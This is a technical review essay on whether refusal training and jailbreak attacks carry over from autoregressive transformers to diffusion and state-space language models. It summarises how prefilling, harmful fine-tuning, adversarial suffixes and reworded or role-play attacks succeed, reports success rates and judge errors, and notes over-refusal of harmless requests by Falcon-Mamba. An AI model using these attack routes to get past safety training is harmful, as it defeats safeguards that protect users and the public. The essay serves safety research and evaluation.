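# Does safety training transfer to diffusion language models and state-space models?

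## How three kinds of language model produce text and learn to refuse

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. Developers worked out most of the methods, and attackers most of the ways around them, on a single design, the autoregressive transformer. An autoregressive model writes its answer from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A transformer is a neural network built around attention, which lets each position in a text draw directly on other positions.

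Two other designs have since become usable language models. A diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks or noise and fills it in over several passes, working on many positions at once. A state-space model still writes from left to right, but it replaces attention with a fixed-size memory of the earlier text, which it updates at every token. Because diffusion changes the order in which text is written and state-space models change how context is stored, a safety method could easily work on one design and fail on the other.

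### One token at a time

Let c stand for everything the model receives before it answers (the user's request and any standing instructions), and let y₁, y₂, …, y_T be the tokens of the answer. An autoregressive model gives the whole answer the probability

p(y | c) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

that is, the probability of the first token given the context, times that of the second given the context and the first, and so on to the end. Generation follows the formula literally. The model computes a distribution over possible next tokens, the software draws one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. Nothing in the cycle goes back. Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models*, count this among the design's limits, along with a waiting time that grows in step with the length of the answer.

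Early tokens matter for safety because they condition all later tokens, which cannot change them. Anyone who can set the opening of the answer before generation begins (prefilling) therefore changes the probabilities of every token that follows. The model continues from the supplied words exactly as it would from its own.

### Filling in a masked answer

Most of the diffusion models in the safety literature use masking. The standard example is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained from scratch in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. For each piece of text, training picks a masking level t at random between 0 and 1 and masks each token with probability t, replacing it with a blank. The network then predicts the missing tokens. Its loss is the negative log-probability of the correct tokens, summed over the masked positions only and divided by t. The network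 is an ordinary transformer without the causal mask, which stops an autoregressive model from using later tokens, so LLaDA can use the text on both sides of every blank.

To answer a request, the sampler places a row of masked positions after the prompt and runs a series of denoising steps. In each step, the network predicts every masked position at once, and the sampler keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again, which is called remasking. When moving from masking level t to a lower level s, it remasks a share s/t of the new predictions. In principle this choice should be random, but Nie and colleagues found it effective to remask the predictions with the lowest confidence.

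Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France, the answer has six positions, and the sampler has three steps. The levels fall from 1 to 2/3 to 1/3 to 0, so the first step remasks four of six predictions, the second remasks two of four, and the third keeps everything. The confidences below are invented.

| Step | Answer going in | Predictions for the blanks | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ | The (0.55), capital (0.70), is (0.40), France (0.62), is (0.58), Paris (0.93) | capital, Paris |
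| 2 | ▢ capital ▢ ▢ ▢ Paris | The (0.88), of (0.81), France (0.90), is (0.86) | The, France |
| 3 | The capital ▢ France ▢ Paris | of (0.99), is (0.99) | of, is |

The sampler filled in the last word of the answer before the first. The first step also produced "is" twice, because each prediction is based only on tokens already in place, not on the other predictions made in the same step. Remasking fixed the error here, since neither "is" ranked high enough to be kept. The user can usually set the number of steps. With fewer steps, the sampler has to keep more tokens at each one, with fewer tokens to base its predictions on. LLaDA also takes the length of the answer as a setting, though surplus positions can be filled with an end marker that the software removes.

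Once a masked diffusion model keeps a token, that token is normally permanent. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes this as rigidity, because later steps cannot correct a word that has replaced a blank, even if the surrounding text has changed. An early mistake therefore constrains the rest of the answer much as it does in an autoregressive model, except that "early" refers to the denoising step, and the mistake can be anywhere in the answer.

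The same procedure works when some positions hold fixed words from the start. The sampler keeps those words and fills the gaps around them, which is called infilling. This is the ordinary task for a masked diffusion model, but an autoregressive model needs special training or a workaround to write towards a fixed later passage.

### Blocks, and noise in place of blanks

Pure masked diffusion refines the whole answer together, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. The usual compromise is to generate the text in blocks, from left to right. The model finishes one block by diffusion, filling in its tokens in any order, then treats it as context for the next. LLaDA offers this as an option after instruction tuning. Its successor iLLaDA, described in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026), uses it for all open-ended answers. It adds a block of blanks,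 fills it, and repeats until an end marker appears. Shorter blocks bring the model closer to autoregressive generation, and with blocks of one token the two methods are the same.

DiffusionGemma, an open model Google announced in June 2026 (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026, *DiffusionGemma*), generates text in blocks of 256 tokens. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), each block starts as tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary instead of blanks. At every step, the sampler accepts the tokens the network is most certain about and replaces the rest with new random ones. A token accepted at one step can be replaced at the next, so the model can correct itself anywhere in the current block. Once the block is finished, its tokens no longer change. The sampler can take up to 48 steps per block but stops when its predictions settle, on average after about twelve.

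Because of that difference, a safety finding that depends on tokens staying fixed once the sampler has kept them holds for LLaDA but may not hold for DiffusionGemma. Bertolani and colleagues note that masking is now the predominant choice, and all five of the large diffusion models in their comparison use it.

### A memory of fixed size

State-space models keep the autoregressive factorisation and its left-to-right order. What they replace is attention. A transformer stores a record of every earlier token and consults all of it at each step, so the store grows with the text. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, start from the observation that attention does not compress its context at all, and propose a layer that does. For each channel of its input the layer holds a short list of numbers, the state h, and updates it at every token:

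hₜ = exp(ΔA) hₜ₋₁ + (ΔB) xₜ

Here xₜ is the current input. The matrix A is learned in training and then stays the same for every token. Its entries are negative, so exp(ΔA) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old state survives. B governs what the current input adds. A readout, oₜ = C hₜ, turns the state into the layer's output. (The term ΔB is a simplification. Gu and Dao give the exact coefficient as (ΔA)⁻¹(exp(ΔA) − I)ΔB, which is close to ΔB when Δ is small.)

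Δ is called the step size because, in the continuous system behind the formula, it is how long the current input acts on the system. If A = −1, a layer with Δ = 0.1 retains about 90 per cent of its old state and takes in little of the new token, while a layer with Δ = 3 retains about 5 per cent and the new token dominates. Mamba's main innovation was to compute Δ, B and C from each token, so that the network can leave its state almost unchanged after a filler word and clear it at the start of a new document. Earlier state-space models used the same values at every position, so they could not adjust how much they retained for each token.

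The drawback is that the layer keeps only the state, so it cannot recover anything that later tokens have pushed out. Small losses also add up. Ten tokens in a row at Δ = 0.1 leave 37 per cent of what the state held before them.

Mamba-2, a later version, simplifies the update. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes it as scaling the old state by a single decay factor between 0 and 1, which still depends on the input. RWKV has developed into a similar design. Gu and Dao describe the 2023 version as a recurrent network derived from an approximation to attention, with a recurrence that did not vary with the input. The sixth version, RWKV-6, made its decay depend on the input, as Mamba's does. Hybrid models put a few attention layers among many state-space layers. The attention layers restore exact lookup of earlier tokens, while the model keeps most of the saving in memory. A safety-relevant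 signal in a hybrid can therefore travel through attention or through the recurrent state.

### How a model learns to refuse

A model that has only been pretrained continues text and has no particular tendency to refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the pretrained Llama-2-7B 330 harmful instructions and judged 68.6 per cent of its answers harmful. The safety-trained chat version gave no harmful answers.

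Refusal training usually begins with supervised examples. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and train the model to raise the probability of the refusal token by token. Preference optimisation comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to score answers the way those people did, and the language model then trains to earn high scores without drifting too far from a frozen reference copy of itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the scoring network. Given a preferred answer r, here a refusal, and a rejected answer h, it minimises

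−log σ( β [ log p(r | c)/q(r | c) − log p(h | c)/q(h | c) ] )

where p is the model in training, q the reference copy, σ the logistic function and β a constant. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the refusal over the harmful answer by more than the reference copy does.

The supervised stage does not require left-to-right order. Nie and colleagues left the prompt intact, masked random tokens of the response, and used the same loss as before, so LLaDA learned to complete a response from any subset of its tokens. They trained it on 4.5 million prompt–response pairs and used no reinforcement learning.

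DPO transfers less smoothly. It needs log p(r | c) and log p(h | c), which an autoregressive model computes exactly by summing its token log-probabilities. A masked diffusion model has only a lower bound on them, which it estimates by averaging over random maskings. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *LLaDA 1.5* that noise in these estimates makes the training signal erratic and, because σ is not linear, also biases it. They reduce the noise by using eight samples for each estimate, each at a different masking level, and by giving the model and its reference copy the same maskings so that much of the noise cancels. Training LLaDA this way on 350,000 preference pairs produced LLaDA-1.5, which gained 4.7 points on a mathematics benchmark and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, a test of answer quality. Preference training on a diffusion model is therefore feasible, but these scores measure general ability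 and provide little evidence about refusal.

A jailbreak is any input or intervention that gets a model to comply with a request its training taught it to refuse. Some jailbreaks require only chat access, while others require the attacker to set part of the answer in advance, control the sampling or change the weights. Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get an answer a specified judge rates as harmful.

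### Refusal in the first few tokens

In 2024, Qi and colleagues argued that so many different jailbreaks worked on autoregressive models because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of the answer. Much of the later literature starts from this explanation. Changing those tokens can be enough to prevent a harmful answer because the answer's probability factorises into the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Training can push the product toward zero by lowering the first factor and leaving the second unchanged.

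Their evidence came from two families of small models, Llama-2 and Gemma. The safety-trained versions began about 96 per cent of their responses to harmful requests with one of a few stock refusal phrases. When the researchers forced Llama-2-7B without safety training to begin with such a phrase, the share of its responses that were harmful fell from 68.6 per cent to between 2.1 and 16.4 per cent, depending on the phrase. The pretrained model could already continue a refusal and lacked only the tendency to start one. Qi and colleagues also measured how much the predictions of the models with and without safety training differed at each token of harmful answers. The predictions differed widely over the first few tokens and only slightly afterwards.

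Prefilling the start of a harmful answer also tested the claim. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content for 42.1 per cent of requests when given the first five tokens of such an answer, and for 57.0 per cent when given forty. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can set the opening of an answer, and some commercial interfaces have allowed it too. Six fine-tuning steps on 100 harmful examples raised the model's share of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent and changed its predictions most at the start of the answer.

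Ordinary training data explain much of this. People who write example refusals do not begin with half a harmful answer and then change course. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own outputs, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces the harmful openings from which it would need to recover.

Qi and colleagues supplied the missing cases by fine-tuling Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, in half the draws placing up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. The success rate of forty-token prefilling fell from 57.0 to 4.5 per cent. The success rate of an optimised adversarial suffix, a string added to the request, fell only by about half, from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent. The training reduced the model's usefulness only slightly, but deliberately harmful fine-tuning still worked as an attack.

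Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain the same pattern differently, by the way next-token predictors learn. After a few words of refusal, the pretrained model can already predict the words that follow, so those positions contribute little to the gradient, the signal that changes the weights. They prove that if the model gives the correct token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its prediction at that position is at most C√(2ε), where C bounds how strongly the weights affect the network's raw scores. Real models meet this condition only loosely, so the theorem is best read as explaining a tendency. In their measurements on two Llama models, the correct token's probability rises sharply after the opening and then levels off, and they regard values around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text.

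In the same paper, a short harmful passage placed deep inside an answer, after a long refusal, could still make the rest of the answer harmful, which suggests that depth is not the whole problem. On this view, the weakness is the model's tendency to continue whatever text comes before, and that tendency is easiest to exploit at the start of an answer. The proof concerns next-token prediction, so it leaves open whether a model that does not write from left to right has the same tendency.

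Other researchers have looked for shallowness inside the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a study of how training methods shape refusal, cites work tracing safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, work attributing over 90 per cent of the causal effect to about 5 per cent of neurons, and a report that altering one neuron can be enough to bypass refusal. Related research locates refusal along a single direction in the model's activations, called the refusal direction. A model's safety behaviour could be concentrated in a few components without being concentrated in the first few tokens, or the reverse.

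In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described current safety training as shallow in Qi and colleagues' sense. It also shows that a model can avoid this pattern by learning to assess a request before committing to a decision. The effect of safety training then spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision. So the concentration on opening words seems to come from the usual training method, not from a fixed property of autoregressive models.

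### The models that later sections use

Safety researchers have mainly studied a small set of models, most of which anyone can download. The diffusion models they usually study are LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream, which Ye, Xie and colleagues built by converting an autoregressive model (*Dream 7B*, 2025). *MMaDA* (2025) extends diffusion to text and images in one network. The state-space model they study most is Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention layers and which Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues trained on 5.8 trillion tokens (*Falcon Mamba*, 2024). The clearest commercial example is Mercury 2.5, which Inception introduced in September 2026 (*Introducing Mercury 2.5*).

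| Model | How it works | Origin | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Masked diffusion | 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Open research model |
| LLaDA-1.5 | Masked diffusion | LLaDA plus preference training | Open research model |
| Dream 7B | Masked diffusion | Weights of Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model | Open research model |
| MMaDA | Diffusion over text and images | Academic project | Open research model |
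| Gemini Diffusion | Text diffusion | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Closed, experimental |
| DiffusionGemma | Block diffusion with random-token noise | Weights of Gemma 4, an autoregressive model | Open weights, experimental |
| Mercury 2.5 | Text diffusion | Inception, 2026 | Closed, in commercial use |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | State-space, no attention | Trained from scratch | Open weights |
| RWKV-6 | Recurrent, no attention | RWKV project | Open weights |
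| Zamba2 | Hybrid of Mamba-2 and shared attention blocks | Zyphra | Open weights |
| Jamba | Hybrid of Mamba and attention layers | AI21 Labs | Open weights, also sold as a service |

Inception reports that its diffusion model Mercury 2.5 runs at 1,107 tokens per second and that customers use the company's models for search, telephone agents and coding tools. These are the vendor's claims, but they suggest that diffusion models are already in public use. Outside researchers can reach Mercury only through hosted services (Inception's interface, Baseten and OpenRouter), so they can't run experiments that require the model's weights. The nearest open counterpart is DiffusionGemma, which has 25.2 billion parameters, about 3.8 billion of them active for each token. Google labels it experimental and intends it for local use by one person at a time.

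The column on origins matters for the question of transfer. LLaDA was trained entirely with the diffusion objective. Dream and DiffusionGemma began as autoregressive models, and DiffusionGemma started from the final, fully post-trained release of Gemma 4. It can still write from left to right with only a small loss of quality. When Dream or DiffusionGemma refuses a request, the refusal may come from its diffusion training or from the autoregressive model it started as.

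## What transfer means, and what plain requests show

When researchers say that safety training "transfers" to a new architecture, they may be making any of four claims:

- Recipes transfer. Developers who train a new kind of model on the usual refusal examples get a model that refuses.
- Weights transfer. A model that already refuses keeps doing so after developers convert it to a new architecture.
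- Attacks transfer. A jailbreak written for one architecture works on another.
- Tools transfer. A filter, defence or monitor built for one architecture works on another.

Safety training can transfer to a new kind of model even when a standard defence does not. LLaDA refuses most plain harmful requests, so the usual training recipe worked on it, but perplexity filters do not suit it. These filters block prompts that a language model scores as very improbable, which catches the gibberish strings that some attacks add. Wen, Qu and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Devil Behind the Mask* that a diffusion model takes in the prompt together with a row of masks. The masks would push the score over the threshold for every request, so the filter would block harmless ones too. They argue this from how the filter works rather than from a test, and scoring only the user's words with a separate model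 would presumably avoid the problem.

A model with weak refusals can still be a poor target for a particular attack. MMaDA gave harmful answers to a third of the plain requests in Wen and colleagues' test, so its training produced only weak refusals. But an attack that needs only chat access and hides the request inside another task succeeded 4 per cent of the time on MMaDA, compared with 80 per cent on LLaDA.

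A tool's design can also transfer when its settings do not. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, built a defence that detects a harmful request from the model's activations and then pushes those activations along the refusal direction. It made one kind of jailbreak succeed less often on transformers, a state-space model, a recurrent model and a hybrid. But for each architecture, they had to find the write site (the output of a layer's token-mixing part, before the model adds it to the running sum of earlier layers) and compute the direction there. They also had to choose the layers and the strength of the push again, because one model's values failed on another.

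### Success rates on plain requests

A plain harmful request, with no disguise and no attempt to steer the answer, is the simplest test of whether safety training transferred. Wen and colleagues' paper and *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both report such tests on diffusion models. Both used JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, and HarmBench, a set of 400 that covers a wider range of harms. The figures are the percentage of requests for which an automated judge rated the model's answer harmful.

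| Model | JailbreakBench, Wen | JailbreakBench, He | HarmBench, Wen | HarmBench, He |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 0 | 15 | 17.7 | 22 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 1 | 10 | 16.7 | 20 |
| Dream 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MMaDA | 33 | – | 29.0 | – |
| DiffuCoder | 29 | – | 22.0 | – |
| DiffuCoder with reinforcement learning | 12 | – | 14.5 | – |
| Dream-Coder | 37 | – | 30.8 | – |

LLaDA is the best evidence that the recipe transfers, because it cannot have inherited its refusals from an autoregressive model. Dream refused almost everything in both papers, but its refusals are weaker evidence because it began as an autoregressive model. The last three rows are diffusion models for writing code. Dream-Coder also began as an autoregressive model, yet it gave harmful answers to 37 per cent of the JailbreakBench requests, so starting from autoregressive weights does not guarantee refusal.

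Bosco and Srinivasan provide the widest comparison for models with a recurrent memory. They sent each model unmodified harmful requests, typically 200, and scored the answers with the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3.

| Model | Architecture | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | State-space | 10.5 |
| Falcon3-Mamba | State-space | 0 |
| RWKV-6 | Recurrent | 3.0 |
| Zamba2 | Hybrid | 8.9 |
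| Llama-3.1 | Transformer | 2.5 |
| Mistral | Transformer | 26.5 |

None of the four models that depart from the transformer gave harmful answers to more than about one request in ten, and Mistral, an ordinary transformer, did worst, so refusal training can work without the attention mechanism. The classifier that judged the answers looks reasonably accurate. Two people labelled 300 answers without seeing its verdicts, and it matched their consensus on 94.8 per cent of the 97 answers used to check it. Its mistakes were all safe answers that it called harmful, so the true rates may be slightly lower. The check covered only Falcon-Mamba's answers.

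A model can also get low rates by refusing too much. One that refused every request would score zero in both tables, and Falcon-Mamba refused 12 per cent of harmless requests worded to sound dangerous.

### Why LLaDA scores both 0 and 15 per cent

The two diffusion papers report different results for LLaDA on JailbreakBench's 100 requests. Wen and colleagues counted no harmful answers, while He and colleagues counted 15. Chance is not a plausible explanation. If the requests succeeded independently with an average probability of 15 per cent, the probability of no successes would be less than one in ten million.

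Both papers score answers in two ways. Keyword scoring searches each answer for 28 phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal", and counts the request as successful if none of them appears. This method is easy to run and repeatable, but crude. It counts an answer as a refusal if it gives full instructions and then mentions that they are illegal, and it counts an off-topic ramble as a success. Evaluator scoring uses another model to classify each answer as harmful or not, given the request. The two scores can differ widely. In Wen and colleagues' HarmBench test, 49.8 per cent of LLaDA's answers contained none of the phrases, but the evaluator rated only 17.7 per cent harmful. For MMaDA on JailbreakBench, the keyword rate was lower than the evaluator's, at 25 per cent compared with 33.

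| LLaDA on JailbreakBench | Wen and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o |
| Answer length (tokens) | 512 | 128 |
| Denoising steps | 32 | 32 |
| Average tokens kept per step | 16 | 4 |
| Success rate, evaluator | 0% | 15% |
| Success rate, keywords | 0% | 29% |
| Average harm score from GPT-4o (1 to 5) | 1.0 | 1.92 |

LLaDA must have written different answers in the two experiments, because the change of evaluator cannot fully explain the difference in results. Keyword scoring involves no evaluator, and both papers use the same list of phrases, yet one found a refusal phrase in every answer and the other found 29 answers without one. Both papers also had GPT-4o rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5 using the same instructions, and the average ratings differ too.

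Length and step count could have changed the answers, though the evidence on length points the wrong way. Wen and colleagues describe a sensitive question that LLaDA-1.5 refused when it had room for only a short answer. Given more room, it acknowledged that the topic was sensitive and then supplied content that could be harmful. On that pattern the 512-token answers should have been the more harmful ones, although a single question is thin evidence. Neither paper tested how the number of steps affects refusal of plain requests. (Wen and colleagues state their settings for the attacks they compared, and presumably used the same ones for plain requests.)

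If length or steps caused the gap, it should also appear on HarmBench, but there the two papers' rates for LLaDA are close, at 17.7 and 22 per cent by evaluator and 49.8 and 53 per cent by keyword. A difference specific to the JailbreakBench runs, such as a system prompt or different formatting around the requests, would fit these results better, but neither paper reports one. A fixed correction would not reconcile the evaluator rates either, because Wen and colleagues' rate for LLaDA is lower than the other paper's on plain requests but higher under two JailbreakBench attacks included in both papers (29 against 18 per cent, and 80 against 63). Wen and colleagues' keyword rates are lower under both attacks.

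The discrepancy remains unexplained, so LLaDA's rate on this benchmark is best treated as a range from 0 to 15 per cent. Dream's rate is much more certain because it was at or near zero in both papers and on both benchmarks.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a success rate as an estimate of the probability that a request from some population succeeds under stated conditions. They argue that comparing two rates is meaningful if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and the measurements estimate them accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first requirement, however many patients it enrolled. This mistake is easy to make with diffusion models because the conditions include a preset answer length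 and a number of denoising steps, so a rate for LLaDA is incomplete without those settings.

The judge's errors affect the second requirement, and they can be large. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four automated judges on the same 596 answers, of which people had labelled about 45 per cent harmful. Gao's error figures imply that HarmBench's own classifier would give a success rate of about 53 per cent, while three small general-purpose models prompted to act as judges would give about 36, 8 and 3 per cent. The classifier caught 97.4 per cent of the harmful answers but also flagged some harmless ones, while the small models missed between 35 and 94 per cent of the harmful ones. The spread among the judges in the diffusion papers is probably narrower, because Gao's small models are much smaller than GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B and Gao did not tune their prompts. Bosco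 and Srinivasan still found that two purpose-built classifiers differed, rating 98 and 78 per cent of Falcon-Mamba's answers harmful under the same attack.

Gao suggests correcting a classifier's success rate by multiplying it by the classifier's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. That would lower LLaDA's 17.7 per cent on HarmBench to about 15. The corrected figure is only a rough guide, because precision depends on how common harmful answers are, and they were far more common in Gao's sample than among answers to plain requests.

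Gao also tested adding a one-sentence refusal before a harmful answer, which is relevant to the long LLaDA-1.5 answer described above. The addition made the small judges reverse 39 to 88 per cent of their correct verdicts, but HarmBench's classifier reversed only 0.4 per cent. A model that opens cautiously and then complies could therefore look much safer under one judge than under another.

Judges also need to be checked on the kind of model they are scoring. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) found that judges agree less with people when the attack, the answering model or the data change. Wen and colleagues checked GPT-4o as a judge of diffusion output. Two people scored 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o about which were harmful in 94 and 93 per cent of cases. All the answers came from models under attack, so the check does not cover plain requests.

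### Architecture or training?

Even with perfect judges, the tables could not isolate the effect of architecture, because the models' training data also differs. The differences within each architecture are as large as those between architectures. Llama-3.1 and Mistral, both transformers, have rates 24 points apart, and the two state-space models are 10.5 points apart. Dream and Dream-Coder, both diffusion models converted from autoregressive ones, are 37 points apart on JailbreakBench. The strongest evidence is DiffuCoder, whose rate fell from 29 to 12 per cent after its developers added reinforcement learning for coding without changing the architecture. If training aimed at better code can change refusal that much, an unknown difference in safety data could easily account for the gap between Falcon-Mamba and Llama-3.1.

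Wen and colleagues call a model "safety-aligned" if its supervised training included any amount of safety-related data, whether or not preference training followed. Two models with this label can therefore have had very different amounts of refusal training.

Comparing models that share their training data can reduce the problem. *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling* (Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues, 2025) did this with nine base models in three groups. The largest group held two versions of Mamba, two transformers and a hybrid, all with 2.7 to 2.8 billion parameters and trained on the Pile, a text collection. The researchers sent each test prompt 25 times, and their statistical model grouped similar prompts so that near-duplicates would not count as independent evidence.

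Mamba models tended to be more vulnerable to prompts that elicit control codes for a computer terminal, while most of the transformers were more vulnerable to prompts that ask for endless repetition and lead the model to drift into other text. But the two transformers in the largest group behaved differently on several attacks, even though they had learned from the same data. The researchers also reached different conclusions when they compared models of similar mathematical ability instead. Comparing models trained on the same data therefore helps, but it does not isolate the effect of architecture. The tests also used prompt injection, which tries to make a model produce output its operator does not want, on base models rather than models trained to refuse. The design is useful for studying refusal, but the results do not apply to it.

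A matched comparison of refusal would need more control than any of these studies had:

- Developers would pretrain one model of each architecture on the same text, at about the same size.
- They would measure harmful answers before refusal training as well as after it, since the change is what the recipe is responsible for.
- Both models would get the same refusal examples. Supervised training alone would make the cleanest test, since preference training is noisier on a diffusion model.
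- Tests of general ability and of harmless requests would show whether one model scored well only because it was less capable or more timid.
- The diffusion model would answer at several lengths and step counts, with repeated samples, and people would check the judge on both models' answers.

Repeating this comparison with other training data would show whether a difference came from the architecture or from one team's set-up. Pretraining such pairs is expensive. A cheaper version would give the same refusal training to existing base models, such as LLaDA's and an autoregressive model of similar size. This would match the safety data but not the pretraining.

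## Why attacks written for left-to-right models often fail on diffusion models

Attackers developed most published jailbreaking methods on autoregressive models, and many of these methods do badly when researchers run them on LLaDA, Dream and MMaDA. Zhang, Xie and colleagues point out in *Jailbreaking Large Language Diffusion Models* that this could mean either that diffusion models are hard to jailbreak or that the attacks don't suit them. Robust models should stay safe as attackers adapt, but if the attacks are just a poor fit, the protection will last only until someone writes better ones.

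The attacks differ in the access they need. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) needs the model's weights to search for a string of tokens, usually added after the request, that makes a compliant answer more probable. The others can work through chat alone. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo use a second language model to reword the request. AIM is a fixed, human-written role-play prompt. ReNeLLM rewords the request and then places it inside a larger task.

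### The argument that denoising filters out harm

He et al. think the diffusion process itself protects the model. When they attacked LLaDA-1.5 with GCG, compliant fragments such as "Sure" appeared in the early denoising steps, but a refusal had often replaced them by the end. They concluded that each step moves the draft a little closer to safe text, which gradually weakens the attack.

Their formal version numbers the steps downwards, from x_T, where every position is masked, to x₀, the finished answer. Each x_t stands for the distribution of possible answers at that step, and S is the set of safe answers. The distance to safety is

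D(x_t, S) = 1 − P(x_t ∈ S)

which is the probability that an answer drawn at step t is unsafe. He and colleagues then assume that every step shrinks this distance:

D(x_(t−1), S) ≤ α_t D(x_t, S), with 0 ≤ α_t < 1

Suppose an attack has pushed the distance up to at most δ when t* steps remain. Applying the inequality once for each remaining step gives

D(x₀, S) ≤ δ · α₁ · α₂ · … · α_t* = δ∏α_t

Suppose an attack succeeds completely at the start, so that δ = 1, and the sampler has 32 steps. If α is 0.9 at every step, the bound is 0.9³², or about 3 per cent, and the attack almost always fails. But the assumption also allows an α of 0.99, which raises the bound to about 73 per cent and leaves only slight protection.

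### What the assumption takes for granted

The proof is only the repeated multiplication above, so the argument depends entirely on α being well below 1 in real models. He et al. justify this assumption by analogy with the physics behind diffusion models. Denoising moves towards text to which the model assigns high probability, and safety training is supposed to have made safe text probable. But a jailbreak works by making unsafe text probable, so in using this analogy they assume that the attack has already partly failed.

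The evidence that D falls also has problems. Nobody can list every safe answer, so He and colleagues draw several answers at each step and count an answer as safe if it contains any of the refusal phrases used in keyword scoring. Their estimate of D is the share of answers with none of these phrases. A good answer to a cooking question contains none of them, so D should stay near 1 at every step. If α were well below 1 for every request, the model would refuse everything. So α has to depend on whether the model treats the request as harmful. Refusal training teaches the model to make this distinction, and a jailbreak tries to change how the model applies it.

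Part of any fall in D could come from the text becoming readable rather than from the model correcting itself. Early drafts are rough, and a draft heading for a refusal may not yet contain a complete refusal phrase.

The published scores give a rough idea of how strong the filter could be. The estimate of D at the last step should be close to the keyword success rate, which is 63 per cent for LLaDA-1.5 on JailbreakBench under both PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo. Since D cannot start above 1, the 32 values of α must multiply to at least about 0.63, so they average 0.986 or higher, which is much closer to the weak example than to the strong one.

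He and colleagues also compare attacks by the product of their estimated α values, which is well below 1 for the attacks that fail and close to 1 for those that succeed. They estimate each α by dividing D at one step by D at the step before, so the product reduces to the last D divided by the first. It therefore measures how much more often the model's answers contained a refusal phrase at the end than at the start, but it can't explain why they did.

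*Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* (Yamabe and Sakuma, 2025) provides a harder test by intervening directly in the denoising process. When a harmful answer replaced the model's own prediction at step 16 of 128, more than 80 per cent of the final answers were harmful, even though 112 steps remained. If D counted the same answers as harmful, the average α over those steps would have to be at least 0.998. At that value, 32 steps would remove only about 6 per cent of the harm. Since kept tokens normally stay fixed, the "Sure" that disappeared under GCG was presumably a prediction the sampler had not kept.

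If the filtering argument is right, an attack should succeed more often when the sampler takes fewer steps. This can be tested, but He et al. varied the number of steps only for requests placed inside a larger task, and they believe such requests escape the filter anyway.

### Sixteen per cent against fifty

He and colleagues began by comparing two GCG results. The attack succeeded on 16 per cent of JailbreakBench requests with LLaDA-1.5, and they cite a rate of about 50 per cent for the autoregressive Llama-3-8B. The second figure comes from *AttnGCG* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2024), which used 100 requests from AdvBench, an older collection, and scored the responses by keyword. With GPT-4 as the judge, the rate was 42 per cent.

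The change of benchmark could affect attack success rates more than the change of architecture. *JailbreakBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reports lower GCG rates than earlier work and attributes this mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. Rates can also vary between papers that use AdvBench, as *SQL Injection Jailbreak* (2024) illustrates. The table gives GCG success rates as scored by model judges.

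| Model | Type | Requests | Success (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Autoregressive | JailbreakBench | 80 | *JailbreakBench* |
| Llama-2 | Autoregressive | JailbreakBench | 3 | *JailbreakBench* |
| Llama-2 | Autoregressive | AdvBench | 48 | Wang and colleagues |
| Llama-2 | Autoregressive | AdvBench | 22 | *SQL Injection Jailbreak* |
| Llama-3 | Autoregressive | AdvBench | 42 | Wang and colleagues |
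| Llama-3 | Autoregressive | AdvBench | 40 | *SQL Injection Jailbreak* |
| LLaDA-1.5, left to right | Diffusion | JailbreakBench | 16 | He and colleagues |
| LLaDA-1.5 | Diffusion | JailbreakBench | 15 | Wen and colleagues |
| Dream | Diffusion | JailbreakBench | 5.2 | Wen and colleagues |
| MMaDA | Diffusion | JailbreakBench | 38.5 | Wen and colleagues |

This attack's success rate on Llama-2 is 48 per cent in one paper and 3 per cent in another. That gap is wider than the one between LLaDA-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, and denoising can't explain it because Llama-2 has no denoising steps. On JailbreakBench, one autoregressive model has a higher rate than all three diffusion models, and the other has a lower rate than all three. The comparison therefore can't show that diffusion protects a model from this attack.

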